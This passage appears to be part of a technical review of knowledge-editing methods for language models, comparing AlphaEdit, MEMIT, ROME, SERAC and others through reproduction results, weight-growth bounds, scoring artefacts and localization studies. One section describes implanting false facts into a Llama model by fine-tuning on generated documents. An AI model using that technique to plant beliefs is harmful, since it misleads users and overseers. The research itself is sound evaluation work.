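Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in twenty rounds of 100. In June 2026, Suresh and Hariharan repeated the test with the released code and confirmed the scores.

| Llama-3-8B | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit, original | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |
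| AlphaEdit, reproduction | 99.3% | 93.4% | 69.0% |

AlphaEdit kept far more of the model intact than MEMIT did, but its locality on CounterFact still fell by more than 20 points. CounterFact tests locality with subjects similar to the edited one, where an approximate guarantee based on a sample is weakest. Locality barely changed on ZsRE, which has easier locality questions. AlphaEdit's lead also depends on the model. On GPT-J, the two methods had similar reliability (98.6% for MEMIT and 99.8% for AlphaEdit) and differed mainly in locality (63.6% and 75.5%).

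Suresh and Hariharan then tried AlphaEdit on other models. It worked on Qwen2.5-3B, with 99.8% reliability, and on two small Llama 3.2 models. Reliability was 48.9% on Phi-3 and 45.3% on Gemma-2, both close to chance under CounterFact's pairwise rule. On ZsRE, both models scored below 1%.

Suresh and Hariharan suspect that AlphaEdit has trouble with Gemma-2 because of a normalisation step after the MLP. AlphaEdit assumes that the MLP output is added directly to the token's vector, but this step rescales it first. For Phi-3, they suspect that the merged weight matrices interfere with finding the subject's key. But Phi-3 scored 46.4%, near chance, before any edit, and gave "Paris" and "Berlin" almost equal probabilities when only one was correct. Editing can't have caused that, and a fault in how the test loaded or scored the model seems at least as likely an explanation.

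They also continued to 10,000 edits, well past the 3,000 that Fang and colleagues had tried. The table shows reliability on CounterFact.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

The scores near 49% are again chance level and don't mean that half the edits survived. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real. In the *BetaEdit* tests, GPT-J still had 95.9% reliability after 5,000 AlphaEdit edits, even though Liu and colleagues made them one at a time and required the new answer to rank first. GPT-J's dip may therefore be a fault in the 5,000-edit run. Llama-3-8B's decline has more support. Its F1 score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and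 its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1.

Even at 2,000 edits, the edited models in the reproduction wrote incoherent text, and their fluency scores were 8 to 15% below the published ones. Suresh and Hariharan found a likely bug in the text-generation code, which mishandled prompts of different lengths in the same batch. Replacing that code appeared to fix the unedited models, but the edited ones still wrote incoherently. The cause could be another bug, or the edits could have done damage that probability scores don't detect.

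### Weight growth and batch-equivalent editing

*Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) showed that the norm of the edited matrices in Llama-3-8B grows continuously as edits accumulate, which may help explain why long sequences of edits fail. Penalizing this growth and using early stopping allowed 10,000 edits without loss on other tasks.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) derived upper bounds on this growth for three kinds of update. Three of these researchers had also written *BetaEdit*.

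| Kind of update | Growth after t updates is at most |
|---|---|
| No term for earlier edits | proportional to t |
| With a term for earlier edits, as in AlphaEdit | proportional to 1 + log t |
| Batch-equivalent | a constant |

Without a term for earlier edits, each update can be as large as the last, and the sizes add up. With the term, the matrix being inverted grows with every edit, so the update at step s shrinks roughly as 1/s. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t grows like log t and is only about 10 after 10,000 updates.

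The third kind of update produces, at every step, the weights that a single batch edit of all the facts so far would have produced. Let Aₜ be the weighted K₀K₀ᵀ plus kkᵀ for every edited key k up to step t. Let Bₜ be the sum of rkᵀ over the same edits, where r is the gap between the target value and what the original weights W₀ return. MEMIT's batch solution is Δₜ = BₜAₜ⁻¹. A new edit adds kₜkₜᵀ to A and rₜkₜᵀ to B, and substituting these gives:

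Δₜ = Δₜ₋₁ + (rₜ − Δₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀAₜ⁻¹

The subtraction in the brackets removes from the update's target any change that earlier edits have already made. If an edit needs to raise an output by 2, and earlier edits to similar keys have already raised it by 0.5, the target becomes 1.5 instead of 2.

The bounds describe the worst case and depend on keys and gaps staying limited in length. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that both can grow with the weights, so the bounds don't rule out explosive weight growth once a model is close to collapse. With MEMIT plus a term for earlier edits, the weights grew dramatically at around 6,000 edits, just as the model's scores dropped sharply.

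The batch-equivalent version of MEMIT lasted longer. Liu and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B, one at a time.

| Edits | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 72.5% |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 70.5% |

The new answer had to be the model's first choice here, so 49.0% generalisation is far above chance, though about half the paraphrases still failed. Locality is low mainly because unedited models already score low under this rule. Qwen3-4B, a smaller relative, gets only about 14%. On Llama-3-8B, even GRACE and SERAC, which leave the weights unchanged, reached only 21.6%. The fall from 11.3% to 8.8% is real damage, but editing does not explain most of the gap between these scores and 100%.

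The way the update is computed also affects reliability. Updating the inverse incrementally was fast, taking 9 hours for 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B compared with 18 for AlphaEdit, but rounding errors built up and reliability on Qwen3-8B was only 81.2%. The 91.3% came from storing the running sums A and B and solving again from the original weights after each edit. Exact equivalence also requires the edited layers to be independent of one another. MEMIT's layer-by-layer procedure breaks that condition, but the method still reached 93.8% with that procedure when it recomputed each target on the edited model.

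In the same study, ordinary AlphaEdit failed on Llama-3-8B after about 2,000 edits, although Fang and colleagues had measured 98.9% reliability after that many. The main difference is the number of updates. Fang and colleagues made their edits in 20 updates, each solving for 100 facts jointly, while Liu and colleagues made 2,000 separate updates, each of which could add its own error. The stricter scoring also reveals damage earlier.

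### The projection or the term for earlier edits?

AlphaEdit adds a projection and a term for earlier edits to the original MEMIT, so its lead over MEMIT doesn't show which addition keeps the model stable. Fang and colleagues credit the projection, which raised editing scores by 28% on average when they added it to MEMIT and two other editors. They print MEMIT's formula with the term for earlier edits, and the comparison would be fair if their baseline used it. But in the *BetaEdit* tests, MEMIT with that term still had 87.1% reliability on Llama-3-8B after 5,000 single edits under the stricter rule. Fang and colleagues measured 65.7% for MEMIT after 2,000 edits, which is hard to explain unless their baseline ran without the term.

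*The Labyrinth and the Thread* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the projection alone by removing AlphaEdit's term for earlier edits. The test required Llama-3 to retain only the latest facts, so forgetting earlier edits did not lower its score. The model's output collapsed into strings of brackets and place names, and its scores on six language tasks fell to zero or nearly so. Putting back the K₀ terms that AlphaEdit leaves out restored the scores to about their original level. If the null space were exact, those terms would equal zero and putting them back would have changed nothing.

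Liu and colleagues made the opposite comparison in the *BetaEdit* tests by giving both MEMIT and AlphaEdit the term for earlier edits. MEMIT then protects the original knowledge with its soft penalty, while AlphaEdit uses the projection. The table shows reliability after 5,000 single CounterFact edits. BetaEdit uses both forms of protection and extends the projection to earlier edits.

| Model | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
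|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 87.1% | 0% | 89.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.3% | 0% | 90.3% |
| GPT-J | 74.5% | 95.9% | 96.6% |

The projection did better than the soft penalty on GPT-J but much worse on the two newer models. After 10,000 edits, only BetaEdit still worked on Llama-3-8B, at 73.2%.

On this evidence, most of AlphaEdit's stability comes from the term for earlier edits, and the projection helps only on some models. However, leakage through the approximate null space need not cause serious damage. The batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit uses the same kind of projection, and Liu and colleagues measured 92.5% reliability and 20.8% locality after 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. Editors that leave the weights unchanged had a similar locality of 21.6%.

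This is theoretically puzzling because Wang and colleagues prove that ordinary AlphaEdit is already equivalent to one batch edit. They measure the gap R from the current weights, which already includes the subtraction described above, while Liu and colleagues write AlphaEdit's rule without that subtraction. Both proofs also assume that keys and target values stay fixed, so they don't cover an editor that recomputes them on a changed model or whose lower layers alter the inputs to higher ones.

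The term for earlier edits works well only when different edits have different keys. Liu and colleagues tried reading the key at the prompt's last token, often a common word such as "is", instead of at the subject. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, reliability was 0% even with the term, compared with 95.6% with keys read at the subject. Several edits about one subject cause a similar problem. Edits to the United Kingdom's prime minister and its monarch would share the key for "United Kingdom", so protecting the first edit would hinder the second.

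## How the methods compare in tests

Developers usually test a method on models and settings they choose themselves, so scores from different papers are hard to compare. In 2023, Yao and colleagues made the first broad comparison of methods under the same conditions. Its rankings are now outdated because it predates AlphaEdit and the other recent editors, and because later studies found that its scoring method, which was standard at the time, greatly overstated how well edits worked.

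### The first common test

Yao and colleagues edited T5-XL (3 billion parameters) and GPT-J with facts from ZsRE and CounterFact, undoing each edit before making the next. They also tested IKE (in-context knowledge editing), which puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Worked examples before the fact show the model when to use new information and when to ignore it. Each cell in the table lists reliability, generalisation and locality for GPT-J, in that order.

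| Method | ZsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 90.2% / 90.0% / 99.9% | 99.8% / 99.4% / 98.9% |
| MEND | 98.2% / 97.7% / 97.4% | 73.8% / 74.2% / 93.8% |
| ROME | 99.2% / 94.9% / 99.2% | 99.8% / 86.6% / 93.6% |
| MEMIT | 99.2% / 87.2% / 99.6% | 99.9% / 73.1% / 97.2% |
| IKE | 100.0% / 99.9% / 59.2% | 99.6% / 72.7% / 35.6% |

SERAC did best on CounterFact, and on T5-XL it scored above 98% on every measure. IKE had poor locality because a fact in the prompt can also change answers to unrelated questions. ROME and MEMIT could not edit T5-XL.

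ROME and MEMIT also failed on OPT-13B, where their reliability on ZsRE was 22.2% and 8.0%, respectively. ROME reached 99.3% on the larger GPT-NeoX-20B, so size was not the reason. Both methods have to invert a matrix built from keys, such as C in ROME's formula, and Yao and colleagues found that the matrix for OPT-13B had no inverse. Approximating the solution by least squares also gave poor results. C has an inverse only if the sampled keys together cover every direction. If one entry of the key were zero for all the sampled text, for example, C would have an eigenvalue of zero, and inverting it would mean dividing by zero. AlphaEdit's formula avoids this problem because it adds the identity matrix before inverting.

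The methods differed more when edits accumulated. MEND handled one edit well but had declined sharply by the tenth. ROME still performed well after 10 edits but had degraded by 100, while MEMIT began to decline after 100, and more slowly. SERAC stayed stable throughout. MEND was the fastest once trained, taking half a second to make 10 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, compared with about 5 seconds for SERAC and more than two minutes each for ROME and MEMIT.

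The portability test changed the ranking most. One edit changed Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, and the one-hop question was which city he lived in as a student. The table shows accuracy on GPT-J.

| Method | Alias for the subject | Reversed question | One-hop question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 17.8% | 1.3% | 5.5% |
| MEND | 42.5% | 0.0% | 11.3% |
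| ROME | 37.4% | 46.4% | 50.9% |
| MEMIT | 27.7% | 47.7% | 52.7% |
| IKE | 88.8% | 93.0% | 55.4% |

SERAC answered 99.4% of CounterFact paraphrases correctly but only 5.5% of the one-hop questions. Yao and colleagues blame its classifier and its smaller second model. The classifier has to detect that a question about a city depends on an edit about a university, and the second model then has to supply the university's location. The test used only questions whose linking fact was already stored in the main model, but it may not have been stored in SERAC's second model. ROME, MEMIT and IKE could all use the facts stored in the main model.

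In another test, the edited fact came before an unrelated question in the prompt. Locality fell to 33.0% for MEND, 39.2% for SERAC, 50.4% for ROME and 60.5% for MEMIT, so the high locality scores in the first table hold only when the prompt doesn't mention the edit.

### Damage to general abilities

Locality questions cover a small part of what a model can do. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made successive CounterFact edits to several models and then ran standard tests of knowledge, arithmetic and reasoning. The table shows accuracy on MMLU for Llama-2-7B, which scored 45.9% before editing.

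| Edits | ROME | MEMIT | PMET | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 44.2% | 45.8% | 45.9% | 45.8% |
| 50 | 27.0% | 45.7% | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 44.3% | 45.9% | 45.8% |
| 500 | not given | 0% | 45.6% | 45.8% |
| 1,000 | not given | 0% | 45.7% | 45.7% |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A score of zero means the model no longer gives usable answers. After 10,000 edits, the models produced only empty strings or random characters. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions tended to decline more slowly. With most methods, scores on two safety tests, TruthfulQA and ToxiGen, also worsened after a few dozen edits. The study concludes that most editors are suitable for no more than a few dozen updates.

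Some of these results don't carry over to other settings. PMET barely changed Llama-2-7B's scores but reduced Mistral-7B's to zero after 20 edits. GRACE's scores on Llama-2-7B fell to zero after 100 edits, but a fault in the set-up seems likely because GRACE leaves the model's weights alone and had perfect locality in other tests. MEND's stability is also doubtful. The paper describes MEND in one place as degrading significantly and in another as preserving the model's abilities, and two later studies found that it destroyed the model.

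AlphaEdit appeared in the same month and does much better on this measure. In *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, He, Song and colleagues (2025) edited a version of Llama-8B trained to reason at length before answering. Its average score on five sets of mathematics problems went from 53.5% to 53.1% after 100 edits with AlphaEdit, but dropped to zero after 100 edits with ROME or MEND. Over a longer run of 20,000 AlphaEdit edits, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Agreed, But Didn’t Learn* that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's scores on MMLU and other general tests fell progressively.

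### Letting the model write its own answer

Many of the high reliability scores depend on a shortcut called teacher forcing. Suppose the right answer is "Andy Burnham" and the edited model starts with "Keir". Under teacher forcing, the test program replaces "Keir" with "Andy" before the model predicts the next word. If the model then predicts "Burnham", it gets half credit for an answer it would not have written. The program also stops after two words, so it ignores anything the model would have added.

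Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much this matters. They built QAEdit, a dataset of 19,249 ordinary questions, and used six editing methods to correct the ones a model had answered wrongly. In their realistic test, a task instruction comes before the question, the model writes freely until it stops by itself, and another language model judges the answer. Average reliability for single edits to Llama-2-7B-Chat was 38.5%, against about 96% under the usual scoring. The table shows five of the methods, including a form of fine-tuning that changes one layer.

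| Method | One edit, usual scoring | One edit, realistic scoring | 1,000 edits, realistic scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 61.1% | 53.1% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.2% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

To find the cause, Yang and colleagues changed one part of the scoring at a time, testing Llama-3-8B on 3,000 questions. The steps for ROME were as follows.

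| Change, added to those above it | ROME's reliability |
|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 98.5% |
| A task instruction comes before the question | 93.0% |
| The model continues from its own words | 85.1% |
| A language model judges the answer | 78.3% |
| The model decides when to stop | 55.6% |

*The Mirage of Model Editing* identifies teacher forcing as the most severe problem in its published abstract, because it reveals both the content and the length of the answer. In ROME's case, the length mattered more. Edited models often gave the right answer but kept generating text, which is a real fault but a different one from failing to learn the new fact. One model repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

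Gu, who is first author on *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, also developed the editor UltraEdit, and the UltraEdit paper contains a partial reply. Gu and colleagues accept that teacher forcing inflates scores, but they object to how the answers are judged. Most target answers have fewer than five tokens, while the test lets the model write up to 512, and they argue that judging so much extra text introduces bias. This objection affects the last step in the table more than the others, and ROME lost 20 points even without that step.

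GRACE's score drops sharply for a different reason. Extra text in the prompt can push the hidden state outside an entry's radius, and GRACE then doesn't apply the edit. On Llama-3-8B, adding the task instruction cut its score from 99.8% to 41.2%, even with teacher forcing.

After 1,000 single edits, fine-tuning averaged 40.5% reliability across three models, while the other methods averaged 2.8%. Yang and colleagues' text gives the average without fine-tuning as 9.3%, but their results table shows that this figure includes fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also had poor locality, ranging from 0.4% to 20.4% on the three models. In another test, on Llama-3-8B, MEMIT did best when it received all the edits in one batch, but no batch size brought either MEMIT or fine-tuning above 30% for 1,000 edits.

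### Putting the facts in the prompt

A study by He and colleagues compared older editors with AlphaEdit and prompting, neither of which Yang and colleagues tested. The study again let the model write freely, and it applied all the edits in each dataset one after another. Its own baseline, SCR, stores the new facts as text, searches them for ones relevant to the question, and adds what it finds to the prompt. IKE and a simpler prompting method, ICE, are given the right fact without searching for it, which makes SCR the more realistic comparison. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ZsRE.

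| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
| ROME | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MEND | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GRACE | 60.3% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 3.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5% | 55.5% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| SCR | 84.4% | 75.6% | 16.0% | 46.4% |
| ICE | 74.8% | 72.8% | 27.9% | 53.8% |
| IKE | 95.9% | 97.7% | 4.7% | 52.4% |

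Locality here seems to measure the share of correct answers, so the drop from 14.3% in the unedited model to 8.4% after editing with AlphaEdit means the model lost about two fifths of its correct answers. AlphaEdit did more damage on a second dataset, drawn from Wikidata, where it reduced locality from 30.2% to 1.3%, while SCR reduced it only to 28.4%.

The methods differ most in portability, which is whether the model can use a new fact to answer related questions. With AlphaEdit, the model learned most of the new answers but seldom used them this way. When a fact is in the prompt instead, the model can read it and combine it with what it already knows. But the fact takes up space in every prompt that needs it, and a search has to find the right text first.

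Models that reason before answering are even harder to edit. In tests by He and colleagues, a reasoning model gave the new answer to 46% of the edited ZsRE questions after 100 AlphaEdit edits, compared with 90% for SCR. One edit was meant to make Dagobert the father of Eteocles. When asked who the father was, the model began with "Dagobert", wrote "Wait, no", and eventually concluded it was Clovis I, which was neither the new answer nor the true one.

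Developers are also building more demanding tests. In *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduced CRAFT, a dataset of real-world facts that they keep updating. It tests aliases, combinations of edits, and whether knowledge tied to other times stays intact. They report that earlier methods hardly achieve balanced results on it and that their own method, KEDAS, does significantly better.

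### Does the model rely on the new fact?

An edited model may give the new answer to the edited question but revert to the old one elsewhere, which Gu and colleagues call surface compliance. They edited 1,000 ZsRE facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct and asked the model to choose, from its own memory, between its original answer and the new one.

| Editor | Writes the new answer | Chooses the new answer |
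|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% |

The paper's title fits RLEdit and UltraEdit, which changed what the model wrote far more than what it chose. Gu and colleagues write that both fall below the unedited model, but their table puts them slightly above it. AlphaEdit largely passed the test, so the title doesn't fit every editor.

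AlphaEdit's edits were still fragile. When the prompt included a passage supporting the old answer, the model chose the new one only 5.9% of the time. The unedited model also tends to follow passages in its prompt, so this result alone doesn't prove that the edits were shallow. Repeated editing gives clearer evidence of a problem. When Gu and colleagues replaced each new answer with a false one and then restored the new answer, AlphaEdit's score recovered only to 56.8%. Facts such as a prime minister's name need repeated updates, though they rarely return to an earlier value.

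A harder test is whether the model uses an edited fact when reasoning through tasks that don't mention it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and a related task was to estimate a bakery's oven maintenance budget. Methods that edit selected weights, such as AlphaEdit, largely failed to affect such estimates. Prompting succeeded, but the model often abandoned the fact when another model argued against it.

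Fine-tuning on many generated documents that treat the fact as true did best. The model used the fact in its estimates and usually defended it when challenged. The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity. Invented events dated near the model's training cutoff, which most resemble ordinary factual updates, were among the most successful edits. But training on a set of documents for every fact takes much more work than computing one weight change.

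### What a successful edit shows about where facts are stored

A successful edit can't by itself identify where the original fact was stored. MEND changes the last three layers, ROME and MEMIT change earlier ones, and SERAC changes none, yet all four scored 90% or more for reliability on ZsRE with GPT-J. So although ROME's developers chose which layer to edit partly from causal tracing, ROME's success doesn't confirm that facts are stored there.

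In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing a fact works better at layers where its tracing effect is strong, as it should if tracing finds where the fact is stored. They separately traced each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, whereas Meng and colleagues had relied on averages over many facts. They then used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers.

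Causal tracing results did not predict edit success. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, yet ROME could still change them.

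ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other measures of success and with fine-tuning, where results varied more. They also tried other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and across all these tests tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation. The largest gains came from a task designed to imitate tracing, in which the edited model had to produce the right answer from a noisy version of the subject.

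Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a fact builds up over many layers and that a strong enough change at one layer can override what the others contribute. On this view, tracing shows where information passes through the model, but not where an edit will work. They still credit tracing with revealing the importance of the subject's last token. Their experiments covered short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so larger models could behave differently.

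In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) later reached a similar conclusion about another behaviour, truthfulness. They studied Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units that make up its attention modules). Earlier work had picked out 16 heads that seemed to encode truthfulness, and simple edits to those heads worked much better than simple edits to random heads. Wang and Veitch then used training to search for the best possible edit to each set of heads. Editing the 16 chosen heads this way worked about as well as training all the heads, but editing 16 random heads often worked just as well. Of 24 random heads edited one at a time, five were each enough on their own.

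That experiment studied a general tendency in attention heads rather than single facts in MLP layers, but the same problem applies to ROME. An edit at layer 6 that makes GPT-J answer "Andy Burnham" shows that layer 6 can control the answer, and an equally successful edit at layer 17 would show the same for layer 17.
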